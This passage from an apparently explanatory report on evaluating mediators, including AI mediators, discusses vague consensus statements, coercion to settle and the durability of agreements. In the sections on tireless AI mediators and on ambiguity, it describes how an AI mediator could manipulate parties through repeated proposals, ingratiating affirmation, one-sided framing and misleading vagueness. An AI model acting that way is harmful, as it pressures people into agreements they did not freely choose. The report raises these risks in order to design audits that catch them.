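Nine of the ten methods had average scores between 1.1 and 2.3, so they mostly produced principles and general directions. The exception was a single draft from a model told to be specific. The judges also read each representative's profile and opinion, and decided whether a statement represented that user better or worse than a baseline draft. The next table gives the results from both judges, GPT-5.4-mini first and Claude Haiku 4.5 second.

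| Method | Share of comparisons won against the baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one draft, no request for detail | 50% and 50% by definition | 1.8 and 1.4 |
| One draft, told to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |
| The platform's own election | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |

The researchers conclude that a statement can't be both as representative and as actionable as possible. A statement that everyone feels close to has to stay near what they already agree on, while one that names an actor or a deadline takes a position that some will reject. The Mill Lane example involves the same trade-off, but the two judges disagree about how strong it is. GPT judged that being specific made the draft much less representative, while Claude judged that it made the draft far more representative than the baseline and only slightly less so than the election winner. No users rated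 the statements, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

Much of the vagueness also brought no benefit. For seven of the ten methods, another method scored better on both measures, according to both judges. The easiest improvement was to ask for detail, which a designer can do by changing the prompt. Still, the scale doesn't suit every topic. One interview on the platform compared bananas with blueberries, a topic that doesn't need a drafted policy.

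Some of the sameness existed before anyone tried to reach a consensus. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that AI representatives wrote without consulting their users began "Technical safety governance is". Across the platform, opinions written this way had an average similarity of 0.75, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.65 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even a good mediator has little to build a specific compromise from when the opinions it receives are nearly identical.

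Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found another kind of change in a nonpolitical game. Players, some of them AI agents, met in random pairs for 40 rounds, described the same abstract shape, and saw how similar their descriptions were. Groups with 12.5% agents and groups with 75% agents converged about equally strongly, but on different kinds of description. About 80% of the final expressions in the 12.5% groups compared the shape to something familiar, such as a rabbit, against 5% in the 75% groups, where words like "triangle" and "square" dominated. The researchers call the consensus in the 75% groups more abstract and less dense in information, although the drop in density was only about 2%.

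The game shows that equally strong agreement can have very different content, which an agreement score alone wouldn't reveal. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, because "triangle" is a definite word, the agents were players rather than mediators, and nobody had anything to lose by being precise.

### People do it too

Human writers also turn vague when they are paid to win support. In *Agora*, 44 students competed for a bonus. One group could hear recorded interviews that explained why people supported or opposed a draft, while a control group saw only how the level of support changed. Both groups raised average support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%.

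The control group's drafts scored lower on overall quality, at 0.35 out of 1 compared with 0.46, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In interviews, some control group students described being deliberately evasive. One added words "that kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself", and another tried to "convolute" it. A student who had heard the recordings similarly concluded that "the less you say, it seems better."

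Specificity scores averaged 1.57 out of 3 in the control group and 1.68 in the other group, which is no real difference in a study of this size. The groups differed clearly in how often their drafts acknowledged opposing views. The interviews show that people discover vagueness as a tactic within an hour, but the study doesn't show that the control group used it more. Both groups had the same bonus, so the study also can't show how specific the students would have been without one.

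### When diplomats are vague on purpose

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for deliberately leaving parts of an agreement unclear. They argue that it lets parties sign what they agree on today, start cooperating, and return to the hardest question when they trust each other more or when it matters less. It also lets each leader defend the deal at home. Insisting on clarity might produce no agreement at all.

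The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a good example. Seven of the twelve countries that signed it claimed parts of Antarctica, three of those claims overlapped, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them. Under Article IV, a country that signed neither gave up its own claim nor accepted anyone else's. The treaty is much clearer about conduct. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets countries inspect one another's stations. More than sixty years later the claims are still unresolved, but researchers from rival countries work peacefully in Antarctica.

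The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland, contained a more troublesome ambiguity about disarmament. The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. But the agreement didn't explicitly require the IRA to disarm before Sinn Féin, the party linked to it, could join the new government. Many unionists insisted that disarmament come first, while Sinn Féin replied that it had signed no such condition. The government took office only in December 1999, and Britain suspended it about ten weeks later. The IRA didn't finish disarming until 2005. The ambiguity may still have been worthwhile, since one side might not have signed in 1998 if the agreement had settled the question.

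The Antarctic countries could leave sovereignty open because they didn't need to settle it to run a research station. In Northern Ireland, someone had to decide within months who could sit in the government. Vagueness is safest when nobody needs the answer soon and the text is clear about what everyone should do in the meantime. The Mill Lane draft meets neither condition, because the council must either close the road or leave it open.

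Diplomats usually know which words they have left unclear, and have lawyers to warn them, but five people who spend 15 minutes with an AI mediator may not notice. If they believe they have settled a question when they haven't, the ambiguity has only misled them. An AI mediator could get most of the benefit of vague wording honestly by writing "We have not agreed whether to close Mill Lane." That sentence is specific, because the council can see from it exactly what remains to be decided.

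### Asking blind readers what the statement requires

Evaluators can test a statement for vagueness by giving it to three people who haven't seen the discussion and asking each to write down who must do what, by when, and how anyone could tell if they hadn't done it. For the full Mill Lane draft, the readers should all write that the council must close the road from 10am to 4pm. They may also notice that it gives no starting date. For the shorter draft, they will probably leave most of the page blank, which suggests that the draft is vague. Conflicting answers would suggest ambiguity instead.

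The specificity scale in *Agora* and the actionability scale in *Habermolt* can measure how vague a compromise is, and a language model can do the scoring. In *Agora*, a model's specificity scores agreed very closely with those of human coders (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that check covered only 12 statements, and the coders had refined the instructions on those same statements.

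Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable. The two judges in *Habermolt* differed by up to a full point on the same set of statements, and GPT always gave the more generous score. Specificity also depends on the question. The students in *Agora* wrote much more specific policies about the minimum wage, which can be stated as a number, than about whether firms should prefer domestic applicants. A fair comparison between mediators therefore needs the same judge and the same questions.

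### Trying it on real decisions

A statement meant to guide decisions should help people make them. Before the mediator writes anything, evaluators can collect about ten decisions that the council or company might face. Readers then use the statement to answer each one "yes", "no" or "unclear". The score is the share of decisions on which most readers give the same answer, either "yes" or "no". Choosing the decisions in advance stops anyone from picking ones that the statement already covers.

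Bakker and colleagues print an example that is good for practice because they chose it at random from the divisive questions with three opinions. The question was whether to lower speed limits. The system's statement describes current limits as appropriate, then calls for stricter enforcement, especially near schools, and more education about speeding. Most readers would conclude from it that the council should put a speed camera outside a school. The statement also suggests that the council should not cut the limit on a residential street from 30mph to 20mph.

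This statement is fairly specific, but on the residential street it goes against the views of two of the three participants. One had written that limits such as 30mph in built-up areas should come down, and another wanted lower limits generally. Evaluators should therefore ask the group members to decide the same cases themselves, then compare their answers with the readers'. Otherwise a mediator could pass the check with a clear statement of something the group didn't want.

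### Showing it to both sides

The easiest way to find ambiguity is to ask people on opposing sides what the statement means. Evaluators could recruit 20 people who want Mill Lane closed and 20 who want it open, and ask them whether the statement supports closure, opposes it or leaves the matter undecided.

| Most who want it closed answer | Most who want it open answer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
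| Supports closure | Opposes closure | The statement is ambiguous |
| Undecided | Undecided | The statement is vague, but both sides can see that |
| Supports closure | Supports closure | The statement is clear, though half the readers dislike it |

The top row describes the most dangerous case, because both sides may strongly endorse the statement and then accuse each other of breaking it. A test like this in 1998 might well have shown that unionists and republicans read the Good Friday Agreement's disarmament clause in opposite ways.

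People sometimes read what they hope to find, even in clear text. To allow for that, evaluators can include a sentence whose meaning nobody could reasonably dispute, such as "The council should close Mill Lane to cars every day". If the two sides also interpret that sentence differently, their different readings of the compromise statement come from the readers rather than its wording.

### Giving it to another group

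A statement that would suit any group discussing the same topic probably doesn't say much about what this group decided. Bakker and colleagues ran a related test by secretly leaving out one or two of the five members' opinions when their system wrote some of its statements. Excluded members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on a 7-point scale than included members did, but rated their quality almost the same. The statements were therefore at least partly tailored to the members whose opinions the system used.

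The half-point gap is modest, but it may understate the tailoring. About half of the questions hadn't divided their groups, and on those the excluded members probably held much the same view as everyone else. Reporting the gap separately for divisive questions would be more informative.

A stricter test uses two groups that leaned in opposite directions on the same question. Evaluators show each group the other's statement without revealing its source. If people endorse it as strongly as their own group's, the statement may be generic, or it may be a compromise that both groups would accept. Applying the statement to real decisions helps to tell which, because a generic statement won't indicate what to decide.

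### What to do with a vague statement

When a statement fails these tests, the obvious next step is to ask the mediator for a more specific one. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, in *Generative Social Choice* (2025), tell their language model to express a "single, clear stance" in great detail and to avoid listing several viewpoints. They can be this strict because their method produces a set of statements for different groups, so no statement has to please everyone. A council might find two specific proposals, with the number of residents behind each, more useful than one proposal that everybody liked.

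*Habermolt* suggests passing the winning statement through a rewrite that adds detail. The group would then have to vote again, because people who endorsed a vague statement haven't endorsed details added later. Putting both versions to the group also shows how much the detail lowers endorsement. If endorsement of the Mill Lane draft falls from 5.8 to 4.8 when the closure goes back in, the council can see that the vaguer version scored higher because it left the closure out.

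## Checking whether agreement came from pressure

Even a specific agreement can be one that a party didn't want. People sign because the session has run late into the night, because the mediator has told them the judge will rule against them, or because they think refusing will get them into trouble with the court.

Mediators also persuade people in legitimate ways. A plaintiff with a weak claim needs to hear that it is weak before she spends her savings on a trial. An evaluator can test for pressure by checking whether the mediator made refusing seem worse than it was, or made it harder to do.

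### How settlement scores reward pressure

Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $40,000, and a trial would cost her $5,000. On average, going to trial is worth $15,000 to her. The defendant offers $10,000, so she should refuse unless she badly wants certainty. If the mediator wrongly convinces her that her chance is 25%, a trial seems worth $5,000 and the offer looks generous. She accepts, and the court records a settlement. If the mediator had described her chances accurately, the mediation might have ended in an impasse.

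Mediators have good reason to care about their settlement rates. *All Rise, the Court Is in Session* (McAdoo) reports a survey of Minnesota trial judges in which 60 of the 134 who answered the question (45%) called a mediator's past settlement rate a "very important" qualification. Slightly fewer said the same of skill at identifying interests beyond the law. *The Current Transitional State of Court-Connected ADR* (Welsh, 2012) describes court programmes that were also under pressure to produce high settlement rates while they lost staff and gave parties less time in mediation.

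Timothy Hedeen's *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2005) gives examples of pressure to settle. It appears in the EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a set of readings for mediators. In one case from Washington State, a party claimed the mediator had said that failing to settle would ruin the mediator's record. In the same readings, the Harvard law professor Robert Mnookin warns that almost anything goes once mediators tell themselves, "if the case doesn't settle, I've failed."

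### What pressure looks like in a courthouse

Some mediators wear people down. Hedeen describes a 65-year-old plaintiff with high blood pressure who tried to cancel a settlement she had reached at the end of a 15-hour session. A Texas man on heart medicine said he had to continue despite chest pains until he was willing to agree. The mediator and law professor James Coben was "stunned" by how many mediators at a training event approved of strongly encouraging parties to skip lunch.

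Some mediators pressure parties by predicting that they will lose. *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (Welsh, 2001) discusses a couple who sued police officers for killing their son. According to their lawyer, the mediator told them some 40 times that they had "zero chance" of success and warned that the case would destroy their family. They settled for $10,000 less than they had demanded and changed their minds the same day. A local leader of a mediators' organisation defended "a little bullying" as part of how mediation works, but the federal court disagreed. Welsh is concerned more broadly that self-determination has come to mean less as mediation has adapted to the courts. Of the early ideal of self-determination, the parents kept only control over the final decision to sign.

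Judges sometimes add to the pressure. One judge in McAdoo's survey tells each side to enter mediation assuming the other will win a pending motion. Both sides at least hear the same warning, whereas a mediator can tell each side something different in a private caucus.

Coben describes mediators who exaggerate progress early on to keep people talking, then warn of stalemate when a deal is close to get the last concession. A mediator may also invent a demand to trade away later. The parties can't check this because they are in separate rooms. Some of these tricks are fairly kind, such as presenting one side's proposal as the mediator's own to help that side save face.

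A mediator can also threaten to report someone. A Florida woman said that, during an eight-hour session, her mediator threatened to tell the judge she had caused the talks to fail. Rules that require parties to mediate in good faith make such threats more believable. Courts adopted these rules because some parties misuse mediation. Lande's *Using Dispute System Design Methods to Promote Good-Faith Participation in Court-Connected Mediation* quotes a litigator who boasts about using it to waste an opponent's time and money. In a survey of lawyers at one Missouri federal court, 18% said that some parties had not taken part in good faith. But Lande argues that the rules are likely to be ineffective and may backfire, and would prefer to require only attendance for a limited, specified time.

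Pressure can begin before the session. Hedeen cites early programmes in which sessions took place in 35% of cases under low to moderate pressure to attend, 56% under fairly high pressure and 90% under very high pressure. In New York, disputes referred by courts were three times as likely to reach mediation as those referred by social services, but less likely to end in agreement. A low agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a programme puts little pressure on people.

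### Why lawsuits reveal so little

James Coben and Peter Thompson published a study of American court cases about mediation in 2006. Coben's *Evaluating the Singapore Convention Through a U.S.-Centric Litigation Lens* later covered nearly two decades of such cases. According to slides from American Inns of Court (2023), an association of lawyers and judges, 569 of the 1,223 cases from 1999 to 2003 (47%) involved disputes over enforcement. From 2013 to 2017, 1,668 of 4,319 cases (39%) did.

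The number of enforcement disputes nearly tripled, but mediation may have grown just as fast. Many disputes also have nothing to do with pressure. They may be about unclear terms, for example, or a lawyer who settled without the client's permission.

People who claim coercion seem to have little success. In the cases Hedeen describes, only one of the people who appealed over pressure to settle won. The American Inns of Court slides present a series of coercion and duress claims that all failed. These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate.

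An absence of successful lawsuits is weak evidence that a mediator behaved well. Legal duress involves a threat of harm that compels someone to act against their will, but an evaluator should worry about much milder pressure too. Confidentiality rules also make it hard to find out what the mediator said, and Welsh reports that parties rarely try to undo mediated settlements at all.

### How many people feel pressured?

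Surveys reach people who would never sue. In Wissler's Ohio studies, 80% of parties said the mediator had not pressured them to accept a settlement, and 85% said nobody else had. The rest include people who felt "somewhat" pressured, and at most 10% clearly reported pressure in answer to either question. The share who felt pressure from the mediator is therefore 20% if "somewhat" counts and no more than 10% if it doesn't. The courts charged nothing for mediation and imposed no financial penalty for failing to settle, so more parties might report pressure in programmes that charge fees or impose such penalties.

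Parties who settled reported more pressure, both from the mediator and from other people, than those who didn't. They also generally rated mediation more highly. A programme that put more pressure on parties could therefore get both more settlements and higher ratings.

Asking participants whether the process was fair won't reliably reveal whether they felt pressured. People who felt more pressured did rate the process as less fair, but the correlation was only −0.19, so differences in felt pressure account for about 4% of the variation in fairness ratings.

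Defendants, businesses and people who had been through mediation before felt more pressured than other parties, yet rated the process as fairer. Wissler found this hard to explain. Perhaps experienced people recognise pressure and accept it as part of the process, while newcomers don't notice it. Coben suspected something similar, writing that sophisticated users have come to expect manipulation and that others "are not so lucky." If that is right, the 80% figure overstates how free newcomers were from pressure. Mediators may also push businesses and insurers harder because those parties have the money to close the gap between offers.

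Some of the pressure may come from the lawsuit itself. Wissler cites a study of settled cases in Washington, DC, in which people who had used mediation seemed no more likely than others to feel pressured by the court to avoid a trial. An evaluator who finds that 15% of mediated parties felt pressured should ask the same question of people who settled without a mediator.

### Does pressing work?

A task force of the American Bar Association (ABA) reviewed 47 studies of how mediators' actions affect results. Wissler (2018) summarises the task force's findings in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*. The table counts effects rather than studies because one study could report several. "Settlement" includes related outcomes, such as whether the parties filed hostile motions afterwards.

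| What the mediator did | Outcome | Better | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed or directed the parties | Settlement | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| | Parties' perceptions and relationships | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommended, suggested or evaluated | Settlement | 19 | 21 | 2 |
| | Parties' perceptions and relationships | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Asked the parties for solutions | Settlement | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| | Parties' perceptions and relationships | 2 | 3 | 0 |

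Pressing the parties improved settlement in 11 of 30 results (37%) and worsened it in 17%. It improved the parties' perceptions or relationships in only 1 of 13 results. Asking the parties for their own solutions looks better on both outcomes, although only a few studies examined it. Caucusing had mixed effects, and parties who spent longer in caucus were more likely to return to court to enforce their agreement.

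The review gave every study equal weight, regardless of rigor. Mediators may also press hardest when talks are already failing, which would make pressing look less effective than it is. Even so, the results give mediators who want more settlements some reason to press, and evaluators good reason to measure more than settlements.

### Many people want a frank opinion

Some parties want a mediator who pushes. Hedeen describes an insurance adjuster who complained after a case didn't settle. The adjuster could have offered more, but the mediator "didn't beat it out of me." A negotiator can blame a tough mediator for a concession that would otherwise look weak. Lawyers sometimes hire a tough mediator to give a client bad news they would rather not deliver themselves.

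Lawyers also want mediators who can judge a case. McAdoo cites surveys in which 84% of Minnesota lawyers valued a mediator's experience in the relevant area of law, and 87% of Missouri lawyers wanted one who knows how to value a case. Although lawyers choose the mediator, their clients' views matter more here because the clients have to live with the deal.

The Ohio surveys suggest that clients welcome some kinds of frankness and dislike others. The table gives Wissler's correlations. A correlation of 0.20 with settlement roughly corresponds to a settlement rate of 60% instead of 40%.

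| What the mediator did | Settlement | Party felt pressured by the mediator | Party found the process fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a particular settlement | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.08 |
| Evaluated the merits of the case | +0.09 | No clear link | +0.10 |
| Suggested possible options | No clear link | +0.04 | No clear link |
| Kept silent about their own views | −0.09 | −0.07 | No clear link |

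In Ohio, parties whose mediator evaluated the case found the process fairer and felt no more pressured. When the mediator recommended a particular settlement, they felt more pressured and found the process less fair. This makes sense, because a party can weigh a comment like "The other driver has two witnesses" and still make their own decision, but "You should take the $10,000" tells them what to decide. The 47-study review is less favourable to frank mediators, but it groups evaluations with recommendations, which the Ohio results suggest have different effects.

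The pressure and fairness figures rely on the parties' own accounts of what the mediator did. Someone who felt pushed may be more likely to remember a suggestion as a recommendation, which would exaggerate the link between recommendations and pressure. Still, the results are a good reason not to penalise a mediator just for giving an opinion. Evaluators should check whether the opinion was accurate and whether the mediator was equally frank with both sides.

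### A mediator that never gets tired

Long sessions tire a human mediator as well as the parties, but an AI mediator can repeat a proposal 20 times without tiring. Suppose a party who doesn't want a deal has a 5% chance of giving in each time the mediator proposes it. The chance that they have given in is 14% after three proposals and 64% after 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real people may become more resistant instead, or leave, which is easier online than in a courthouse. But someone whose court has ordered them to attend an online session may not feel able to leave.

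An AI mediator can also apply pressure by being pleasant. In Bergen and Kraus's roommate study, the AI affirmed students about twice as often as professional mediators did, yet the students attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues afterward, so the affirmation didn't obviously make them more willing to settle. But they were only preparing and had no proposal to accept. A system that spent ten minutes agreeing with someone and then recommended a settlement might be hard to refuse. Trust ratings probably wouldn't reveal this pressure, because in that study they didn't distinguish the AI from the humans.

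One-sided framing is harder to spot. A model summarising a dispute can lead with one party's weakest point and leave out the other's. Because it can repeat this in every case it handles, a small slant could affect thousands of people, whereas a biased human mediator affects only the people in their own cases.

In a group, the mediator can appeal to the majority. "Four of you already support this version" may be true and useful, but it also implies that the fifth person is holding everyone up. In the Habermas Machine experiments, opinion moved towards the initial majority more often than away from it, which could reflect either good arguments or a wish to fit in. An evaluator could separate these explanations by telling only some groups, chosen at random, how many members support each draft. If more holdouts give way in those groups, some of them did so because they knew how many others agreed.

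Researchers reported in August 2026 that AI agents reach consensus more often when their relations are described as positive. When agents negotiate for people, an organiser could therefore get more agreements by adding a friendly sentence to the agents' instructions, without improving the terms for anyone. Running the same disputes with a neutral description would show how much of the agreement rate depends on that sentence.

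AI mediators can keep a complete record of what they told each party in private, which helps auditors. Few human mediators could produce such a record.

### Asking people whether they could have refused

The cheapest test is a short set of exit questions:

- Did you feel free to end the session without a deal?
- What did you think would happen if you refused?
- Did the mediator keep urging something after you had turned it down?
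- If you could decide again tomorrow, would you make the same choice?

Someone other than the mediator should ask participants these questions in private, including those who didn't settle. The evaluator should report "somewhat" as a separate answer to avoid the ambiguity in the Ohio figures.

The second question matters because, as Hedeen points out, a threat can coerce someone who believes it even if nobody could carry it out. Some people will mention real costs, such as a lawyer's fees. Others will say the judge would hold it against them if they didn't settle, although under national standards for American court programmes, courts should not react badly when parties fail to settle. The share of people who settled while believing in a penalty that didn't exist is a useful measure of pressure, and it works even if they don't realise they were pressured.

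Small surveys can miss a problem. If 50 people settle and none reports pressure, the true share could still be as high as about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of people approximates this upper limit. To rule out anything above 1%, an auditor would need about 300 people with no reports of pressure.

### Letting people change their minds

A cooling-off period lets either party cancel an agreement within a few days, without giving a reason. Welsh proposed one, Hedeen recommends adopting her proposal, and Welsh repeated it in 2012. Welsh also suggested reminding parties during mediation that they can go to trial, and using a caucus to let them reconsider a tentative deal. Reilly (2023) proposes that courts tell people at the start about cooling-off periods, their rights, and ways to counter possible abuse. The parents who sued the police officers regretted their settlement within hours, so even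 a one-day period would have helped them.

Cancellations also give evaluators a number to report. Suppose two mediators each handle 100 similar cases, with a three-day period to cancel:

| | Agreements on the day | Cancelled within three days | Agreements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator A | 70 | 2 | 68 |
| Mediator B | 80 | 16 | 64 |

B looks better at first but worse by the end of the week, because many people cancel their agreements. These cancellations don't prove that B pressured people, since some may have cancelled in the hope of a better offer. Asking people why they cancelled would help. A low cancellation rate wouldn't prove that people agreed freely either. People who are tired of a dispute may not want to reopen it, and someone who agreed because they believed a false prediction will probably still believe it a few days later.

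During a cooling-off period, neither side can rely on the deal, and a party might use the delay to extract one more concession. A programme that doesn't want to let people cancel could instead ask them three days later whether they would have cancelled, which is easier but a weaker check.

### Reading the transcript

Transcripts can reveal pressure that the parties didn't notice. Two people who don't know the outcome should read each one and count specific events:

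- proposals that the mediator repeated after a party had refused them, with nothing new added
- messages that the mediator sent after a party had asked to stop
- claims about the other side that don't match what the other side said
- warnings about refusing, and whether each one was true
- appeals to what most of the group wants

The two readers should not know whether the parties settled, because the same sentence can sound like helpful advice if the talks failed and like bullying if they ended in a deal. If the readers often disagree, the definitions need more work.

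If a mediator privately tells each side how likely it is to lose, an evaluator can check whether the predictions are consistent. Suppose the mediator tells a landlord that he has a 70% chance of losing and tells his tenant that she has a 60% chance. If one of them must win, the two chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%, so the mediator has made at least one of them too pessimistic. Where a judge could award part of the claim, the evaluator can compare the amounts that the mediator told each side to expect.

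An evaluator can also have an AI mediate the same dispute twice, swapping the landlord's and tenant's names, speaking order and writing styles but keeping the facts the same. If the AI more often predicts that the less fluent writer will lose, its framing is biased. This test suits AI mediators because a human would remember the first run.

Transcripts of real mediations are confidential, so evaluators need the parties' consent to read them. People who agree to be recorded may be more comfortable with the process than those who refuse, and human mediators may behave better when they know someone will read what they said. Paying volunteers to act out a dispute avoids the confidentiality problem, but they have less to lose than real parties.

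### Rerunning a dispute that shouldn't settle

Simulated disputes with no acceptable deal can test whether a mediator stops when it should. The test is more informative if each one is paired with a dispute that should settle and is identical except for one party's fallback. For example, a tenant in the dispute that should settle is negotiating to stay in her flat. In the other version, she learns from her private instructions that she has found a better flat for the same rent. She should now refuse any deal that keeps her where she is, and a good mediator that learns about the other flat should help her see that.

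The evaluator runs both versions many times and compares how often they end in agreement:

| | Agreement when a good deal exists | Agreement when one party should refuse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator C | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Mediator D | 75% | 10% | 65 points |

An evaluator who tested only the ordinary disputes would choose C for its higher agreement rate, but D is much better at identifying when a deal is worth making.

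The percentages depend partly on how easily the simulated tenant gives in. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, telling the parties to compete or to compromise changed the success rate far more than most mediators did. Evaluators should therefore run the test with both stubborn and compliant tenants, and score what the mediator does after the tenant first says no. The mediator passes if it asks about her reasons and then accepts them, even if a compliant tenant later changes her mind unprompted. It fails if it repeats the offer, praises her for being reasonable and mentions how disappointed the landlord will be, even if a stubborn tenant still refuses.

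## Checking whether agreements last

Two people can freely sign a clear agreement and be in dispute again within months. Evaluators therefore have to follow up months later and ask whether the parties did what they promised, how they get along now, and whether either has returned to court.

Few evaluators check whether agreements last. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, describes the longer-term results of mediation in civil cases as a major gap in the research. The existing follow-up studies suggest that what produces an agreement on the day often differs from what produces a good result later.

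### When good agreements don't predict good results

Pruitt and colleagues observed 73 sessions at community mediation centres in New York State for *Long-Term Success in Mediation* (1993). Sixty-three sessions (86%) ended in agreement. Four to eight months later, the researchers interviewed the complainants, who had brought the disputes, and the respondents. In these interviews, 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents reported compliance with the agreement. If about 60% of the agreements held, only about 38 of the 73 sessions (52%) produced a deal that the parties kept.

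Respondents' sense that the process had been fair predicted long-term success, but the quality of the agreement did not. This may be because respondents usually have to do most of what an agreement requires, such as paying money or turning the music down. A respondent who felt ignored has less reason to keep complying once nobody is checking.

The researchers had at most 63 agreements to compare, so a correlation had to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, and they could have missed a modest effect of agreement quality. The result is still a reason for evaluators to be careful with any score that uses well-drafted terms as a sign that a deal will last.

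Reports of compliance also depend on whom the evaluator asks. In a later study in Maryland's small claims courts, people rated their own follow-through on the outcome at 4.7 out of 5 on average, and the other side's at 3.7. Both averages describe the same group of people, so they should be close if people report accurately. An evaluator who asks only one party will get a figure that is too high or too low, depending on whether the question is about that party's own compliance or the other side's.

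### What observers saw in Maryland's small claims courts

Most follow-up studies treat all mediation as the same, although one mediator may spend an hour asking questions and another an hour giving advice. For the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), researchers sat in on 116 cases and recorded what each mediator did. Volunteers mediated the cases, mostly contract or landlord-tenant disputes, on the day of trial in sessions that averaged just under an hour. A few of the volunteers ran settlement conferences, in which they may recommend terms. The researchers surveyed the parties immediately before and after the sessions, phoned them about four months later, and checked the court records after 12 months.

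About half of the cases (49%) ended in agreement. The table shows the outcomes associated with more use of each technique, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the parties' attitudes beforehand and whether anyone had called the police.

| What the mediator did more of | Agreement | Straight after the session | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucusing | No clear effect | Parties felt more pressured and powerless, and less satisfied | More returns to court, and less belief that talking helps |
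| Eliciting the parties' own solutions | More likely | Parties felt less pressured and better understood | Fewer returns to court |
| Reflecting back emotions and interests | No clear effect | Parties felt more able to make a difference | No clear effect |
| Offering opinions and solutions | No clear effect | No clear effect | Parties were less satisfied with the outcome |

The 12-month records suggest that caucusing makes cases much more likely to return to court, a problem the agreement rate alone would not have revealed. According to the researchers' model, moving another 10% of a session into caucus multiplies the odds of a return by about 1.8, which would raise a 35% chance to 49%. The margin of error is wide, and the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.8.

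The researchers are not cautious enough about this finding. They argue that they accounted for each case's difficulty, but they could adjust only for the difficulties they measured. A mediator may separate two people because of something in the room that no survey recorded, and the same thing may later lead them to return to court. The model also fits 21 factors to only 97 cases. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 21 factors needs about 210 returns to court, ten per factor, which is more than twice the number of cases.

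The link between eliciting and agreement has a different weakness, which is how the researchers measured eliciting. They counted a mediator as eliciting when she asked for ideas, but also when she summarised what the parties had agreed or handed them a written agreement. A session heading for a settlement would therefore score higher on eliciting even if the mediator had done nothing to bring the settlement about. The link with fewer returns to court is less vulnerable to this, because the researchers controlled for whether the parties had agreed.

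An exit survey can miss the drawbacks of a mediator's approach, most clearly when the mediator offers opinions and solutions. This made no detectable difference to how people felt that day, but months later, those whose mediators had done more of it were less likely to say that the outcome was working or that they would recommend the process. In the Ohio surveys, parties disliked recommendations but welcomed a mediator's view of the merits. The Maryland category combines recommendations and views, so it can't show which of them was linked to the less favorable answers later.

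### Did agreeing keep people out of court?

At the end of the District Court sessions, parties who had reached agreement were more satisfied, felt better understood and felt less powerless than parties who had not. None of the long-term measures differed significantly between the two groups. Four months later, people who had settled were no more likely than the others to say that things were going well.

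Another result from the same research project seems to contradict this. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016) compares 96 cases that went to mediation or a settlement conference with 101 similar cases that did not. The researchers took the comparison cases from times when the courts offered no mediator, including Wednesday afternoons in Baltimore, when the service stopped for the study. Cases that settled in mediation had a predicted 21% chance of returning to court for enforcement within a year, against 42% for all other cases. That is a difference of 21 percentage points, or half the risk, though the researchers call it a 21% decrease.

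The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. In the smaller analysis, the estimate also showed fewer returns after an agreement, by a broadly similar amount. It just missed statistical significance, which doesn't mean that agreements had no effect.

The surveys differ because they compare people who settled in mediation with different groups. In the first study, everyone had been to mediation, so the comparison group was people who had tried to settle there and failed. In the second, it was everyone else, including many who had gone straight to trial. People who settled did better than this second group on whether the outcome was working. Both findings can be true if taking part in mediation helps people whether or not they settle.

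The second study gives some support to that explanation. Months later, people who went through mediation reported a better relationship with the other side than people who went through the ordinary court process. But the researchers found no such improvement associated with reaching an agreement in mediation. The benefit seems to have come from the conversation, and an agreement rate would count every conversation that ended in an impasse as a failure.

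Mediation might merely sort cases, with easy disputes settling and staying settled while hard ones go to trial and later return to court, and the mediator making no difference. If so, cases that failed in mediation should return to court more often than unmediated cases without an agreement, because mediation would have removed the easy ones. The researchers saw some signs of the opposite, but the results were too inconsistent for them to draw a conclusion. The cleanest test would compare returns to court among all the mediated cases with returns among all the comparison cases, whether or not they settled.

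The study can't show whether mediated agreements last longer than ones the parties negotiate themselves. Only 15 comparison cases in the analysis settled without help. They returned to court about as often as other cases, but with so few, their true rate of return could easily match that of the mediated agreements.

Returning to court is also an imperfect sign that an outcome has failed. The researchers counted appeals, requests to take money from wages, and landlords' petitions for eviction warrants. A landlord who wins at trial may need a warrant as a routine next step, and only a party with a verdict can appeal it. This makes verdicts look less durable than settlements. The count also misses unpaid settlements when the creditor gives up on collecting.

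### Caucusing with separated parents

A broken agreement does more harm when two people have to keep dealing with each other. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016) applies the same method to 270 parents in disputes over custody and visits. The researchers phoned the parents about seven months later and reached 117. They also checked whether either parent had filed a hostile motion within a year, such as one accusing the other of breaking a court order.

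| What the mediator did more of | Agreement | Straight after the session | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucusing | No clear effect | Parents thought better of the mediator but felt more hopeless | No clear effect |
| Eliciting the parents' own solutions | More likely | Parents felt better understood and more able to work together | No clear effect |
| Reflecting back emotions and interests | Less likely | Parents felt better understood and more able to work together | Parents cooperated better |
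| Directing the conversation | No clear effect | Parents thought worse of the mediator | More hostile motions |

Parents who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and didn't take sides. But they were less confident than before the session that they could work with the other parent. An evaluator who relied on ratings of the mediator would have favored caucusing despite this loss of confidence.

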